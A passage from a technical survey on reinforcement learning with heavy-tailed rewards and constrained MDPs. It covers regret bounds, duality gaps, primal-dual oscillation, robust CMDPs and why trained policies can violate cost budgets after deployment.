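Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, use a trimmed mean. The estimator computes a lower and an upper cutoff from half of the observations, clips the other half to these cutoffs, and averages the clipped values. Their method assumes finite variance and tolerates an adversary who replaces a small fraction of the rewards. They prove that such an adversary can make ordinary Q-learning converge to values that are arbitrarily far off. Because the adversary deliberately changes the mean reward, this result does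 not show that naturally heavy-tailed rewards would cause the same failure.

### Learning with heavy-tailed rewards

Zhuang and Sui built these estimators into two standard algorithms. Heavy-UCRL2 keeps a set of plausible models of the environment and acts on the most favorable one. Heavy-Q-Learning truncates each reward before the usual update and adds a larger bonus for exploration. Over T steps, the regret of Heavy-UCRL2 is of order

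DS√(AT) + (SAT)^(1/p),

where D is the diameter, the longest expected time the agent needs to get from one state to another by the fastest route.

The first term comes from learning the transition probabilities and is the same as for bounded rewards. The second comes from learning the rewards and eventually dominates when p is below 2, but how long this takes depends heavily on p. With D = 10, 100 states and 5 actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the second term overtakes the first after about 2 billion steps if p = 1.5, but after fewer than 200 if p = 1.1.

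They also proved that no algorithm can improve on the rate T^(1/p) in the worst case. The proof relies on rare, large rewards. For p = 1.5, suppose the best action gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.001 and another action gives the same reward with probability 0.0005, so their means are 0.1 and 0.05. The learner has to distinguish an event that happens once in 1,000 trials from one that happens once in 2,000. This takes roughly 100 times as many trials as telling apart two actions that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.1 and 0.05.

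Zhuang and Sui tested both algorithms on extremely heavy-tailed rewards, with finite moments only below order 1.1. On two small synthetic problems, both earned more on average over 30 runs than ordinary Q-learning and a Bayesian method designed for light tails. Q-learning and the Bayesian method did better at first but settled on inferior policies before finding the best one.

A third experiment compared truncation with clipping on MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. The researchers added heavy-tailed noise to the reward. A neural network version with a rising truncation threshold learned a near-optimal policy. A version that clipped rewards to between −5 and 5, the best fixed range found in tuning, got stuck on a worse policy, as did a version with no cap. The noise was symmetric, so large positive and negative errors tended to offset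 each other, which made this an easier test for both methods than one-sided costs would be.

*Tackling Heavy-Tailed Rewards in Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) extends these results to problems with very large numbers of states by describing states and actions with numerical features. The method fits rewards with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so a single extreme observation has limited influence on the fit. Regret over K episodes is of order K^(1/p) for p below 2, which matches a lower bound. If the rewards have finite variance, the rate is of the same order as for bounded rewards. The regret bound also adapts to the noise, so the part caused by heavy tails vanishes if rewards are deterministic, whereas bounds for truncation methods depend on the raw size of the rewards even then.

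*Quantile of Means* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for problems with finitely many states. If losses are nonnegative and have finite variance, the paper's regret bound for bounded losses still holds, up to constants, and the algorithm does not need the variance as an input. One refinement of the bound does not carry over because its proof requires bounded losses.

These results suggest that the speed of learning depends mainly on whether rewards have finite variance, rather than whether they are bounded. For example, an engineer who can justify a limit on the variance of revenue does not need a limit on revenue itself to obtain the √T rate.

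*Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows the distribution of losses to change arbitrarily between episodes. Its algorithms skip observations above a threshold and correct for the resulting bias. When the transition probabilities are known, they achieve regret of order T^(1/p) in a changing environment and log T in a stable one, without advance information about which type of environment it is. For unknown transitions, the paper adds a condition that keeps the average loss from becoming negative after truncation, and the rate for a stable environment becomes (log T)².

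The exact rates are still unknown for linear bandits, which are single-decision problems with numerical features. *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2025) keeps the factor T^(1/p) but reduces the dependence on the number of features n. At p = 1.5, the upper bound falls from order n to order n^0.83, while the lower bound is of order n^0.67.

Most of these algorithms need a value for p, and many also need an upper bound on the p-th moment. The guarantee no longer holds if p is set too high, while a value that is too low slows learning. Estimating p from data is hard because the estimate depends on the rarest observations.

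### Heavy-tailed costs under a budget

There is little research on learning under a budget when rewards or costs are heavy-tailed. All the learning algorithms just described are for problems without constraints. Some recent work on constrained problems, such as *SteinGate* (2026) and Tetteh and Fleming's *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), is about rare episodes with a high total cost, which can occur even when the cost of each step is bounded.

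With robust estimates, the confidence bonus for a state and action in an optimistic feasible set would shrink like N^(−(p − 1)/p) after N visits, instead of 1/√N. These bonuses add up to at most about p·n^(1/p) over n visits, so the earlier arguments for bounded costs suggest a total violation of order T^(1/p). Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 after a million episodes at p = 1.5, compared with 1,000 for bounded costs. None of the papers above proves this for CMDPs, and a proof would also have to handle errors in the transition probabilities.

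A small margin would require even more data if costs were heavy-tailed. With H steps per episode and a Slater constant of ζ, requiring zero violation multiplies the data needed by about (H/ζ)² when costs are bounded. For heavy-tailed costs, the exponent would be p/(p − 1) instead of 2. If ζ is 5% of H, the factor is 400 at p = 2, 8,000 at p = 1.5 and 3.2 million at p = 1.25.

The amount of data can be large even for a single policy in a single state. Suppose the learner wants to certify that the Pareto cost, whose mean is 3, meets a budget of 3.5 with 99.9% confidence. The error limit of the truncated mean is

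4 u^(1/p) (ln(1/δ)/n)^((p − 1)/p).

This falls to 0.5 after about 9 million observations with p = 1.4 and u = 15, and after about 290 million with p = 1.25 and u = 6, which also correctly describe the same cost.

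## How a constraint can be violated although both assumptions hold

With a budget of 0.2, the two-action example has bounded rewards, a strictly feasible policy and no duality gap, but an algorithm can still return a policy whose cost is five times the budget. The two assumptions describe only the problem, so they do not determine which of several equally good responses a learner picks, when an engineer stops training, or whether the real dynamics match the simulated ones.

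### Infeasible policies at the optimal price

At the optimal multiplier λ* = 10/9 ≈ 1.11, the policy that always plays "fast" has the same score as the best feasible policy, so a learner that picks a single action may choose "fast". Estimating the multiplier more accurately would not prevent this, because the value used here is already exact.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) explain in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* why the problem is common. Every optimal policy of the constrained problem also maximizes the Lagrangian at λ*, but other policies can maximize it too, and some of them break the constraint. For a fixed multiplier, some deterministic policy always maximizes the Lagrangian. If the constrained problem can only be solved by randomizing, that deterministic policy does not solve it, even though it maximizes the Lagrangian.

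The example is a robot that moves between a base and two areas. From the base it must go to one of the areas, and from an area it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each area and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Written as a cost, each constraint limits the share of time outside an area to 2/3. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability is optimal and gives each place exactly a third of the time. A strictly feasible policy also exists. If the robot instead leaves an area with probability 1/4 at each step, it spends 40% of its time in each area.

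The multipliers λ_1 and λ_2 act as rewards for time spent in the two areas. If both are below 1, the robot spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little time for the areas. If one is above 1 and higher than the other, the robot stays in that area forever. At the optimal values, λ_1 = λ_2 = 1, all three places give the same reward, so every policy maximizes the Lagrangian and the optimal multipliers do not determine what the robot should do.

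Calvo-Fullana and colleagues respond by making the multiplier λ part of the state. They train one policy on many combinations of state and multiplier, so that it learns the best response to every value of λ. After deployment, the system continues to update λ at regular intervals by comparing its measured costs with the budget, and the policy adapts to the new value. The multiplier thus carries information about how much the system has exceeded the budget in the past.

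Under Slater's condition, with bounded rewards and unbiased cost measurements, the long-run average cost stays within budget with probability 1, and the average reward comes within αB²/2 of the optimum, where α is the step size and B is the largest difference between a single cost and the budget. If an agent repeatedly faced the two-action decision with α = 0.1, the gap from the optimum would be at most 0.032, compared with a best reward of 0.111.

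In the robot example, the policy kept switching between always leaving an area and always staying there. Neither behavior meets the requirements, but the time average was exactly a third. In a larger test with four areas, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met their minimums.

An ordinary primal-dual method produced the same switching, but only while training continued. It also switched late, because it had to relearn its policy each time the multiplier crossed the threshold. In one case it switched about 8,000 rollouts after the crossing.

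The guarantee holds only if the deployed system keeps measuring its costs. It also covers only the long run, so single rounds can still violate the constraint.

### The average of a training run and its last policy

A learner that changes its policy gradually, instead of jumping to the best response, can also fail to settle. The Lagrangian of the two-action example can be rewritten as

L = 1/9 − 0.9 (p − 1/9)(λ − 10/9),

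where p is the probability of playing fast. This is a bilinear problem, meaning that it is linear in p for a fixed λ and linear in λ for a fixed p. Li and colleagues use bilinear problems to show why plain primal-dual updates may never converge. In the simplest case, one player chooses a number x to maximize xy, and the other chooses y to minimize it. With step size α, they update at the same time:

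x ← x + αy and y ← y − αx.

The solution is x = y = 0. Each update moves the pair at a right angle to the line that connects it to the solution, so the pair circles the solution and drifts outward, and its distance grows by a factor of √(1 + α²) per step. If the pair starts at a distance of 1 and α = 0.01, it is at a distance of 1.65 after 10,000 steps, while the average of all the pairs so far is within 0.01 of the solution. A theorem about the average can therefore be correct even though the last pair is farther from the solution than the first.

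In the two-action example, p cannot fall below 0, which stops the outward drift. With α = 0.01, the updates end up cycling p between 0 and about 0.22, so the expected cost moves between 0.1 and 0.3 and averages exactly the budget of 0.2. An engineer who stops training at a random moment has nearly an even chance of deploying an over-budget policy.

Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, observed similar swings on real data, though in supervised rather than reinforcement learning. Their model predicted whether offenders would reoffend, and the constraints required its predictions to stay nearly the same if a person's recorded gender or race changed. Even after accuracy had settled, the model violated at least one constraint in 85% of the iterations they plotted.

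Li and colleagues use optimistic updates to stop the rotation. In each round, the method takes a trial step based on the previous round's information, then returns to its starting point and takes the real step using information from the trial point. A simple version for the multiplier replaces the latest gradient g_t with 2g_t − g_(t−1), which extrapolates the most recent change. In the problem with x and y, applying this rule to both players makes them drift inward instead of outward. After 10,000 steps with α = 0.01, the distance is about 0.61 instead of 1.65.

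For language models with a KL penalty, the last policy and multiplier provably approach the optimum at an exponential rate if the method can optimize over all possible policies. The theorem requires bounded rewards, a strictly feasible policy, and a reference model that gives every response nonzero probability.

Their toy experiment has one prompt and two responses. The first response earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0, and the constraint limits the probability of the first to at most 0.3. The reference model already gives the first response with probability 0.3, so the best policy is to leave the model unchanged. The optimistic method converged to this policy, and its distance from the optimum shrank by a roughly constant factor each round. The plain method kept oscillating, even though always giving the second response would have satisfied the constraint with a margin of 0.3.

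They also trained a 7-billion-parameter language model. The optimistic method met the safety constraint with a competitive reward, while the plain method ended with worse safety. However, they had deliberately chosen large step sizes that make plain updates unstable. The test therefore shows that optimistic updates work better under bad settings, but not how much they would help in a well-tuned run.

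### What a limited policy class adds

The zero-duality-gap theorem covers all randomized policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues proved that if two policies' action probabilities differ by at most ν in every state, summed over all actions, their occupancy measures differ by at most ν/(1 − γ) in total. With ν = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, the total difference is at most 0.2, so up to 10% of the policy's discounted time can go to different states and actions. If those have high constraint costs, a policy with almost the same action probabilities can be well over the constraint's limit.

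The earlier bound on the dual value does not limit how much the trained policy violates the constraint. In an experiment on a grid with a safe and an unsafe bridge, groups of neighboring squares had to share the same action probabilities, which made the policies coarser. The duality gap grew as the groups became larger, and with the largest groups the agent did not learn a successful policy.

Elenter and colleagues bound the violation by comparing the model that minimizes the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier with the best solution among all functions. If the model class can match any function to within ν, the constraint values of the two differ by at most a constant times √ν, so halving the bound requires a class four times as accurate. The constant grows with the multiplier, so the bound allows larger violations when the requirements are stricter.

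In the experiment, richer models reduced the largest violation by up to a factor of ten. The last model was about as accurate as one chosen at random from all the models produced during training, and it met the constraints about as well. This helps explain why deploying the last model often works in practice.

The result requires a stronger version of Slater's condition and a curved objective, which gives each multiplier a single best response. The bound does not apply to the two-action example because its objective is linear, as is that of any CMDP in terms of its occupancy measures. Adding a KL penalty or a bonus for randomness makes the objective curved but changes the problem slightly.

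Li and colleagues' guarantee weakens in the same way for neural networks. The last policy reaches only a neighborhood of the optimum, whose size depends on the errors in each policy update. Li and colleagues also have to assume that the network can represent a strictly feasible policy.

### One policy for several possible dynamics

Engineers often train in a simulator and do not know the real dynamics exactly. A robust CMDP therefore replaces the single model with a set of possible models. V_r becomes the lowest expected reward across the set, and V_c becomes the highest expected cost. A strictly feasible policy must keep its expected cost below the budget by a margin in every model.

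Even if a strictly feasible policy exists, the duality gap can be positive. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) assumes that such a policy exists (Slater's condition) but states that strong duality may still fail. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a problem in which it fails.

The earlier corridor with two doors shows why. Suppose the agent cannot tell which of two possible maps is real. On the first map, the doors stand in a row, and getting through both earns a reward of 1. On the second map, the agent starts at either door with equal probability, and each door leads straight outside. Going through it also earns 1 but sets off an alarm with a cost of 1. The cost budget is 0.5. Let p and q be the probabilities of going through the first and second door, and ignore discounting.

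The first map always gives the lower reward, pq, and the second map always gives the higher cost, (p + q)/2. An agent that never goes through a door has a margin of 0.5.

| Policy | Lowest reward | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1/2, q = 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| p = q = 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| p = q = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One coin toss at the start: always go through, or never | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With one known map, the right action probabilities could imitate the coin toss. On the first map, those probabilities are p = 1/2 and q = 1. On the second map, the agent can start at the second door, so the same policy sets off the alarm too often. No single choice of p and q averages the occupancy measures correctly on both maps. The best feasible reward is 0.25 and the dual value is 0.5, so the duality gap is 0.25.

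Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, explain in the same way, but in general terms, that the worst-case model changes with the policy, so the set of occupancy measures is no longer convex. The table also suggests that an agent can close the gap if it may toss a coin once and remember the result. But this requires storing several policies, and each run still follows only one of them.

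### The epigraph method and its missing guarantee

*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) shows that gradient steps on the Lagrangian can also get stuck at a bad policy, even when the multiplier is right. The reward may have its worst case under one model and the cost under another, and the two gradients can then cancel. In the paper's example with γ = 0.9, such a policy is worse than the best one by at least 1.69, on a scale where a single discounted total is at most 10.

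Their epigraph method drops the multiplier. It picks a target reward b and looks for the policy that minimizes the larger of two shortfalls:

Δ_b(π) = max(b − V_r(π), V_c(π) − d).

If the minimum is zero or less, some policy reaches the target within budget, so the method raises b. Otherwise it lowers b. In the corridor, a target of 0.25 is achievable, but the smallest possible Δ_b for a target of 0.3 is about 0.025. The search therefore correctly ends at 0.25.

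This reformulation is exact and needs only a feasible policy, but Δ_b is hard to minimize. The algorithm follows the gradient of whichever term is larger, so the two gradients never cancel. It assumes accurate estimates of each policy's worst-case values and their gradients, and a starting distribution that covers every state. The paper's main result was that the method finds a near-optimal policy after about 1/ε⁴ evaluations. An erratum now states that the proof contains an error and that this result is incorrect.

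*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) explains the failure with an example that has three states, two actions and two possible models. Always choosing the first action has a cost of 0.1, and always choosing the second has a cost of 0.505. Any small change from the second policy raises the worst-case cost, because the changes that would lower the cost differ between the two models. Gradient steps that start at the second policy therefore stay very close to it.

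They also proved that finding a near-optimal policy in robust CMDPs is NP-hard, even if the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and action. Unless P = NP, no algorithm, this one included, can solve every such problem in polynomial time. Deciding whether a feasible policy exists is also NP-hard, so in general no algorithm can check Slater's condition efficiently either.

Gradient methods do work in some special cases. One is when each policy has a single worst-case model of the dynamics, for example because only the costs are uncertain.

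Ganguly and colleagues avoid the search over b. When a constraint is violated, their method reduces the worst violation; otherwise, it improves the objective. They prove that it returns a near-optimal policy with no violation after about 1/(ε²ξ²) updates, but they assume that the optimal policy itself has a known margin ξ, which is much stronger than Slater's condition. In the two-action example, the optimal policy uses the whole budget, so it has no margin. Without this assumption, their bound rises to about 1/ε⁴ updates and allows a violation of ε. Both results also assume that one policy is best from every starting state, which helps exclude the hard cases.

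In the tests, only the new method found a feasible policy for a swimmer in a river with six positions, while the epigraph method stayed over the limit. The new method took 49 seconds, and the epigraph method took 191 to 290 seconds, depending on the discount factor.

### Dynamics that change after training

A policy can satisfy its constraint on the model it was trained on and still violate it when deployed. An agent trained only on the first corridor map would learn to go through both doors, since nothing on that map sets off an alarm. Its measured cost would be 0 in training but 1.0 on the second map, twice the budget.

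Much smaller changes are enough to violate the constraint if the trained policy uses its whole budget. Suppose wear raises the cost of careful from 0.1 to 0.12 in the two-action example. Always playing careful still leaves a margin of 0.08, so Slater's condition holds. But the deployed policy plays fast with probability 1/9, so its expected cost rises from 0.2, the full budget, to about 0.218. The theorems use the margin of the most cautious policy, which is rarely the one deployed. Training with a budget of 0.18 would have left enough room for this change but reduced the reward by a fifth.

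Training for a set of models does not guarantee that a policy will satisfy the constraint either. Ganguly and colleagues tested neural network policies on CartPole, a task in which a cart must balance a pole. At test time, every method except theirs exceeded the limit, including a robust version of the rule that switches between reward and cost steps. This was a single simple simulation, so it is weak evidence about which method would best handle a real mismatch.

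### The cost of a single episode

Even with the right policy and the right model, individual episodes can exceed a limit on expected cost. The optimal policy in the two-action example incurs a cost of 1.0 in one episode out of nine on average. Over ten episodes, the chance of at least one such episode is about 69%.

If costs are never negative and the expected cost is at most d, the probability of a cost of k·d or more is at most 1/k. With d = 0.2, a cost of 20 could still occur in one episode out of 100. If such a cost would destroy the machine, the limit has to hold in every episode. This almost-sure constraint usually has no strictly feasible policy.
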